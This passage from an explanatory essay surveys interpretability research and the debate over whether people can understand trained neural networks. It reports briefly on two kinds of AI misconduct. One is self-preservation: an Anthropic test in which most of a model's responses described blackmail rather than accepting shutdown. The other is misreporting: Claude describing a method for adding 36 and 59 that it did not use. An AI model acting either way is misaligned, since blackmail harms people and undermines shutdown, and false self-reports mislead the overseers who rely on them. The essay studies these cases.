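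An explanation of one network may not apply to the next either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that track whether the number of 1s in their input so far is odd or even. All 30 are always right, but ten of them need only two units to represent the answer, while nineteen need three and one needs four.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Switching off parts and watching the results is also a standard method in the study of the brain, where nobody can check the conclusions against a known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried such methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I. They simulated the chip, which has about 3,500 transistors, and had it run three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

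"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip running three video games. Nearly half of the removals made no difference, and a similar number stopped all three games. The rest affected some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and another did not. A researcher who didn't know the chip might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

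Jonas and Kording also compared the activity of transistors with the brightness of the picture on the screen. The activity of some transistors was strongly related to brightness, although none of them specifically processes it. Jonas and Kording had complete data about every transistor, far more than anyone has about a brain, but their methods still did not reveal how the processor was organised.

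This is a serious warning for research on neural networks, which uses similar methods and also has complete data. A probe that finds a concept in a chess network resembles the comparison with brightness, and a unit that a model needs for only one task may be like the Donkey Kong transistor. But researchers can do more to a network than remove parts. Replacing the Texas features with California ones tests whether those features represent what researchers think they do, since random damage would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

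The test also suggests a remedy, which is to try each method on a system whose workings are already known. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirming that the two rules relied on different components. Their method found different circuits for the two rules, and the circuits were not interchangeable. That makes it more believable that the models did copy rare and common tokens in the same way.

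### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to understand in the first place. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this by forcing nearly all of a network's weights to stay at zero during training. Each unit therefore had only a few connections and couldn't easily mix many concepts.

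One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. The researchers traced this to a handful of components. Early in the network, one unit detects a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. A later attention head looks back for the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. A person can follow this as easily as a short program. On average, circuits in these networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

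The researchers estimate that networks of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones with the same ability. Their networks were also far less capable than current commercial models, and understanding them doesn't explain a model already trained in the usual way.

### More limited aims at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who had earlier led the analysis of the network that adds modulo 113, reported that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. It had tried using them to detect harmful intentions in users' requests, and ordinary probes had done better. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced a wider move away from complete reverse engineering and towards specific problems on which it can measure progress.

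The change makes sense if the aim is to catch harmful requests, since a probe can be accurate and takes little compute to run. The team accepted less understanding of the algorithm to get better predictions about a few things that matter in practice.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes growing interest in research on circuits and notes that explanations can take other forms. In the 1990s, for example, researchers sorted the internal states of small networks into groups and described how the networks moved from one group to another as they read a sentence.

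### Reading the words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced Anthropic's newest method, the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations in the middle of a model into a list of words. The lens also explains less than a complete circuit would, but it covers more of what a model does.

The researchers first measure how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the model's final activations, for the current token and all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

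scores = *U* × *J* × *h*.

Here *h* is the list of activations, *J* is the table of average effects, and *U* is the model's last step, which turns final activations into scores for words.

The averaging separates what an activation generally stands for from what it does in a single prompt. Suppose changing one activation raises the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three prompts, an average of 2. Changing another raises it by 6 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in each of the other two, an average of 0. Only the first activation would make "spider" appear in the lens.

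In one example, the researchers told the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model wrote only the numbers, but between them the lens showed "halfway" and "done", as well as words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in a program or identified what a protein does before writing anything about either.

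Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the activations that the lens can read. The model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning when it couldn't write down the steps. The lens therefore seems to show information that the model uses, at least for some tasks.

This kind of lens is simpler to set up than circuit tracing, because it needs one table per layer instead of millions of trained features. But unless researchers extend it, it finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the part that it reads. For 36 + 59, it might show that the model was about to answer "95", but it would not show the two paths that led to that answer.

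## Do the builders of neural networks already understand them, and could anyone?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think the builders of neural networks already know what matters about them, whereas people who study chess networks and language models assume there is something left to find out. They criticize mysterianism, the view that people can't understand the human mind, and in particular its extension to machines that people designed. In their view, whoever builds a neural network knows its structure, its purpose and the mathematical function it is supposed to approximate, so calling it a black box is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

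Stockfish's developers know all of this about their network, because they chose its layers, use it to score positions, and trained it to match the scores that a search produces.

### From one unit to many

Guest and colleagues compare neural networks to logistic regression, a formula that statisticians understand well:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*s*)).

Suppose *x* is White's lead in pawns and *p* is the chance that White wins, ignoring draws. With *μ* = 0 and *s* = 1, White's chance is 50 per cent when material is level, 73 per cent with an extra pawn and 88 per cent with two. Both settings have a plain meaning, since *μ* is the lead at which the chances are even and *s* determines how much difference a pawn makes.

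A unit in a neural network does much the same calculation, and a network consists of many such units. Alon Zakai, who wrote a reply to the preprint, quotes the argument's central question: if people understand one unit, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?"

Guest and colleagues also answer the objection that nobody can predict what a large network will do. They reply that nobody can predict a double pendulum for long either. Its two rods, hinged end to end, swing chaotically, but physicists have its equations and don't call it a mystery. This is a good answer, because people can understand a calculator without knowing its next result, and the same should hold for networks.

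They still have to explain why so many researchers say they don't understand networks. They answer that these researchers aren't using "understanding" as a technical term, and that such statements help to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* gives an example of what they mean. In a test by Anthropic, a model could either blackmail someone or accept being shut down, and 84 per cent of its responses described blackmail. The essay objects to treating this as a decision the model reached by moral reasoning, since the prompt had left it only two ways to continue the story.

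In *The Black Box Myth*, a Cybernetic Forests newsletter about the essay, the same writer says that the data explain why models write what they do, but adds, "We just don't know what the precise mechanism is." That is a large concession, because that mechanism is what interpretability researchers are trying to find.

### The algorithm in between

Zakai is a software engineer at Google with a doctorate in neural computation. In his June 2026 reply, *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*, he uses Marr's three levels to argue that builders know the task at the top and the arithmetic at the bottom, but not the algorithm in between. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also applies Marr's levels to language models.

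He gives the example of a language model that summarises a scene from a fantasy novel about a man called Crevyzik. The name almost certainly never appeared in the model's training data, but the model summarises the scene correctly. It may treat the name as a placeholder, like *x* in algebra, or it may do something else. Knowing that the model predicts text by multiplying numbers doesn't tell us which it does.

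For a similar reason, understanding a single unit is not enough to understand many units together. Millière and Buckner define a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a mechanism's parts, how they affect each other, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Someone who understands a single unit knows only about the parts. Suppose one unit computes "or" and another computes "and". A third unit subtracts the second output from the first and switches on if the result is above 0.5. Together the three compute "exclusive or", which no single unit can do. If training had set the third unit's weight on the "and" output to 0 instead of −1, they would compute ordinary "or", even though each unit would still do the same kind of sum.

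Understanding logistic regression also depends on knowing what *x* is. In the chess example, a person chose *x* to be White's lead in pawns. After the first layer of a network, each unit's inputs are the outputs of other units, and nobody decided what those outputs stand for.

Zakai relies more on a mathematical result. A large enough network can approximate any reasonable function, and one that runs repeatedly and reads back its own output can in principle carry out any computation. A single logistic unit can do neither, so builders who know only the parts have ruled out very little. This is true, but it concerns what networks could do, and Zakai says nobody knows whether training explores the whole range of possible algorithms. Guest and colleagues could accept the theorem and still maintain that real networks "can only but provide correlations", as they write in another passage he quotes.

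The small networks that add are better evidence against the view that builders already understand their networks in every sense that matters. Their builders knew the structure, the purpose and the correct answer to every sum, but other teams took several years to work out most of the method the networks use to add.

### Is it only the data that people don't know?

Guest and colleagues do grant that people are ignorant of the data a network stores in compressed form. They compare networks to databases, which hold facts about the world without understanding it. When someone searches a digital library, the interesting part is what the documents contain, not the search language.

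Zakai replies that compressing data takes an algorithm too. He borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang, who imagined a file with a million worked sums. The best way to shrink it would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program instead. The compressed file would then contain a procedure and hardly any data.

Zakai also imagines a database of chess positions and results whose developer has added a hidden feature. If a position isn't in the database, the program looks two moves ahead to see whether every line ends in a win for the same player. Users get an answer either way and can't tell whether it came from the records or the calculation. Even if they knew every game in the database, they would have to investigate the program to find out.

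Modular addition is an even clearer case, because the data are fully known. Anyone can write out the addition table modulo 113, but researchers didn't know the network's method, which uses circles and waves that appear nowhere in the table.

This gap can also matter in practice. KataGo's developer knew how the program was built, what it was for and how it had trained, but not why it neglected ring-shaped groups. Researchers could produce the failure whenever they liked and still didn't know why it happened. That counts against a reply Guest and colleagues could give, that this was an ordinary failure of prediction, as with the pendulum.

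Only the preprint's objection to one bad inference holds up. Some people argue that since nobody knows how these models work, they may be conscious. As Zakai agrees, this doesn't follow, because not knowing how an algorithm works is no evidence that the algorithm is special.

### A claim to two governments

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the AI industry understood its products, which companies should be reluctant to claim if they profit from mystery. The firm told President Biden that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem, and made the same claim to the British parliament in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* for a House of Lords committee. It was defending open-source models, and said that the advances ensured their integrity.

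Yudkowsky and Soares report that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded, "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false." Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had repeated the claim at a US Senate forum but admitted under questioning that it wasn't true. The other signers of the statement to Biden were Yann LeCun (then head of AI research at Meta), the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and about a dozen others. Carmack said he hadn't proofread it and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody involved has corrected the record with either government.

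University researchers have since told the US government the opposite. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission on the government's plans for AI, states that current systems are black boxes. Its contributors work on interpretability, so they too have an interest in the matter. Since both sides can gain financially from their claims, we can't tell who is right from their commercial motives.

Andreessen Horowitz and Guest's team also made different claims. A post in Communications of the ACM states that "we know exactly how deep learning works", which is close to the preprint's position and is defensible as a description of structure and training. Andreessen Horowitz said that researchers had recently made the logic behind a model's conclusions transparent, which is false under any definition. Even two years later, Anthropic's researchers were satisfied with their explanations for only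 about a quarter of the prompts they traced.

### Understanding the recipe

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) agree with Guest and colleagues that people understand how they make networks, but think people hardly understand the result. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what each line does. After training, what the network has learned is stored in millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know feels they grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

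One possible test of whether someone understands a neural network is whether they could write it directly instead of training it. There might be a language, at a level between the weights and the behaviour, in which a person could do this for a strong Go network. The networks for modular addition roughly pass, since anyone with the formulas can choose weights by hand that add correctly. No chess or language network comes close to passing.

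They doubt that such a language exists for hard tasks, because the account would be too long. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. They expect any short list of rules for Go to leave out many others that matter. Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games alone, assuming 800 moves with 100 choices for each. A rule that eliminates half of them still leaves about 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

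The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A useful rule applies at every move, so one that halved the choices each time would cut 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games to about 10¹³⁵⁹, which is still a huge number. More importantly, a task can have a huge number of cases and a short solution. For example, one rule covers all trillion pairs of numbers that can be added modulo 1,000,000. People have written Go manuals for centuries without reducing strong play to instructions, which is stronger evidence. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to read.

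They make another argument about object recognition. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. None of these facts follows from a general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know similar sorts of facts about each. A network that does as well must contain a comparable number of facts, which no summary can replace.

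Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying the architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error, which are short and allow useful changes. Stockfish's developers, for example, made it stronger by giving its network new inputs for attacks between pieces, without needing to read its weights.

But people can follow a recipe without knowing why it gives the result it does. The team that discovered grokking could not explain it. Nanda later explained much of it, at least for one network, by studying the trained weights. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had tried hard to understand the finished network, and that what happened during training then "just fell out".

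The pessimism of 2019 was normal at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could find out what these models were doing. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda describes his field as a "bold hypothesis" that the models have real structure inside them. The hypothesis has held up in small networks and in parts of large ones, but nobody has yet used it to write a large network by hand.

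### Almost nothing now, probably more later

Yudkowsky and Soares rate present understanding even lower. They say all the research so far has produced less than one-thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had of their machine, though they admit they didn't calculate this. They compare knowing a network's weights and training rule to using quantum physics to explain a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels turn at different speeds. The physics is correct and applies to every gear, but it isn't what the person asking wanted to know.

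Using Deep Blue as the standard for understanding a machine overstates how well its designers understood it. They knew what each number in the program stood for, but often not what its value should be. Still, no one has a comparable understanding of a language model.

They are more hopeful about the future. They answer "Probably" to the question *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* and give their reasons in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*. Scientists once thought that life could never be reduced to chemistry. As late as 1903, Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to a "vital principle". Claims that something will stay mysterious forever have mostly been wrong. That record is a little selective, since some limits have held, such as the one on forecasting the weather months ahead. But those are mostly limits on prediction, and meteorologists still understand storms quite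 well.

Their better argument is that intelligence is regular. Bees have brains specialised for building hives and can't build dams, but humans built nuclear reactors with roughly the same genes that let their ancestors chip stone axes. If every task had needed its own machinery, there might be no general principle to find. Since humans didn't need new machinery for each task, evolution must have produced something that works for many of them.

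Lillicrap and Kording could accept all of this. The thing that works again and again may be a way of learning that is short enough for genes to encode, while what each brain learns is long and messy. A science of intelligence could then succeed and still leave any particular brain or network unexplained. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this view when they concede that a language model may have no short, complete description, since the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread across a thousand places. They compare it to a burning log. People know what fire is and how to make it, even though nobody will ever be able to say which splinter will become the first ember to drift west.

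### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Much of the disagreement is over what "understanding" means. Zakai says that Guest and colleagues' definition differs from other scientists' but isn't wrong. Asking which discovery should change each side's mind is more useful than arguing over the definition.

| Writers | What they want from understanding | What should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
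| Guest and colleagues | Structure, purpose and target function | Networks that share all three but work differently |
| Zakai | The algorithm | A proof that training produces only simple statistics |
| Lillicrap and Kording | An account short enough to pass on and build from | A strong Go or vision network that someone wrote by hand |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The full meaning of the numbers | Engineers who can debug a language model like ordinary code |

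Researchers found that thirty small networks could all tell odd from even but did not all represent the answer in the same way. This should trouble Guest and colleagues. They could call the difference a detail, and for some purposes it is one. But it is hard to call the algorithm a detail when two networks agree on every test and then fail in different cases, which is why Marr cared about algorithms.

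The claim that networks provide only correlations is an empirical one, and the evidence is against it. Networks trained on examples do learn only from patterns in data, but we can infer little from that about what they compute once trained. A trained network can do more than look up which things tend to go together. The modular addition networks, for example, add pairs of numbers that were not in their training data, using a method that researchers can write down.

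Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Zakai mainly in how they rate progress. They estimate that interpretability is somewhere between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. The range is this wide because nobody knows how far there is to go.

### Can a network be too long to explain?

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers look for a proof that nobody can understand a network trained on a complex task. They think the obstacle may be incompressibility. Something is incompressible, in the mathematical sense, if a computer couldn't rebuild it from any text much shorter than the thing itself.

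By this standard, AlphaZero's chess network is highly compressible. It learned from the rules of chess and its own games, so the rules, the training program and the starting number for its random choices determine its weights, apart from small differences in how the hardware runs. All of that would fit in a short booklet, but the booklet would explain almost nothing, because a reader would have to repeat the training to get the network from it. Similarly, the rules of chess determine every tablebase but do little to explain it. So for games, the length of the description can't be what prevents understanding.

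Language models are different, because much of what they contain comes from the world. But facts can be incompressible without being hard to understand. A telephone directory can't be shortened much, yet anyone can use it, because the way to look up a number is the same on every page. If a language model kept its facts separate from its methods, people could understand the methods without studying the facts. However, training doesn't keep them apart, and a model may use a shortcut to answer a question while also working the answer out. People would have to study actual networks to learn whether facts and methods can be separated, because they can't settle that with a theorem about compression.

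### When there is no shortcut

Another argument for a permanent limit is based on computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if there is no faster way to find its result than to run it step by step.

His best-known candidate is a row of black and white cells. A cell in the next row is black if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. With 1 for black, a single black cell grows like this:

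| Row | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 3 | 11001 |
| 4 | 1101111 |

Nobody has found a shortcut to the middle cell of the millionth row, although nobody has proved that there isn't one.

If large networks are like this, people will never predict all their outputs without running them. That limit would be permanent, but it would apply only to prediction, because anyone who has read the rule for the cells knows the algorithm completely. Guest and colleagues are right about this, and their pendulum is another example. Irreducible processes can also have features that are easy to predict. For example, the pattern above gets exactly two cells wider with every row, and one can quickly prove this from the rule.

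Physicists can often describe a system without following each step. They can't track every molecule in a gas, but temperature and pressure describe it well, and Zakai points out that physicists learned things this way that weren't obvious from the laws for single particles. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the same approach would work for brains. Gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. The units of a trained network aren't interchangeable either, so averaging over them would lose most of what the network had learned. To describe a network more briefly, people will have to find out how its parts are organised.

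### Too much for one head

The most practical argument is about human memory. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers want a model's description to be both detailed and short enough for people to grasp, which may be impossible for a model that takes up a terabyte. It also describes the idea that models reason in steps people could follow as an assumption.

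The limit Michie called the human window applies here too. Anthropic's largest feature set for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained 30 million features. One person reading one feature's label a minute, eight hours a day, would need 171 years to read them all. A thousand people could do it in about two months, but none of them would understand the model, because the labels don't cover how the features affect each other.

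No single person understands every part of an airliner either. The engineers who design the brakes need to know the aircraft's weight and landing speed, but not how the engines burn fuel. Engineers can share the work of understanding an airliner because they designed it in sections that affect each other in only a few ways. Neural networks are not trained to have such sections, and a trained network may have connections between all its parts.

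So memory sets a firm limit only for a network that doesn't divide into parts. Lillicrap and Kording allow that brains may turn out to be modular enough to understand, and the same could be true of some networks. Builders can also push training in that direction, as OpenAI did when it trained networks with few connections, though this takes a lot of computing power. The limit therefore seems to depend partly on how builders choose to train a network and how much computing power they are willing to use.

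### If a machine does the explaining

People could also hand the job of interpreting a neural network to another AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce, in which a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in the network, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. The summaries for the positions active on this question mentioned dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model got the answer right.

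A machine wrote the summaries, but the understanding they led to is surely human. Anyone can follow the explanation and use it to guess that the model would have less trouble with 9.9 and 9.83, since no month has 83 days. It doesn't matter who found an explanation if people can understand it and apply it to a new case.

It is harder to say what people gain from an explanation they can't take in. In 1976 mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. They know the theorem is true, but many of them felt they hadn't learned why. The compact proofs about small networks are similar. People can rely on the accuracy such a proof guarantees if they understand the program that checks it, which can be far simpler than the program that found it.

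Such a proof gives people a reliable prediction but not the algorithm. That may be all anyone needs for a bridge or a medical device. But having the proof shouldn't count as understanding the network, because someone who has only the proof can't say what would happen if a weight were changed without getting another proof.

Explanations that read well are riskier than ones nobody can read. Claude gave a clear account of how it added 36 and 59, but it hadn't used the method it described. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) suggests judging explanations by whether further experiments bear them out. It also warns that testing research methods on simple, hand-picked cases may lead to methods that find only the simple mechanisms researchers expected. A machine might be less biased toward familiar ideas, and people could test its stranger proposals by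 experiment even before they understood the point of them.

Lillicrap and Kording raise a last possibility, that people will never understand such a network but a future superhuman AI will. Ken Thompson's endgame table held only positions and moves, but such an AI could at least try to explain the network to people, and try again more simply if they didn't follow. If there were no simpler explanation, people would have to trust the AI or test its predictions.
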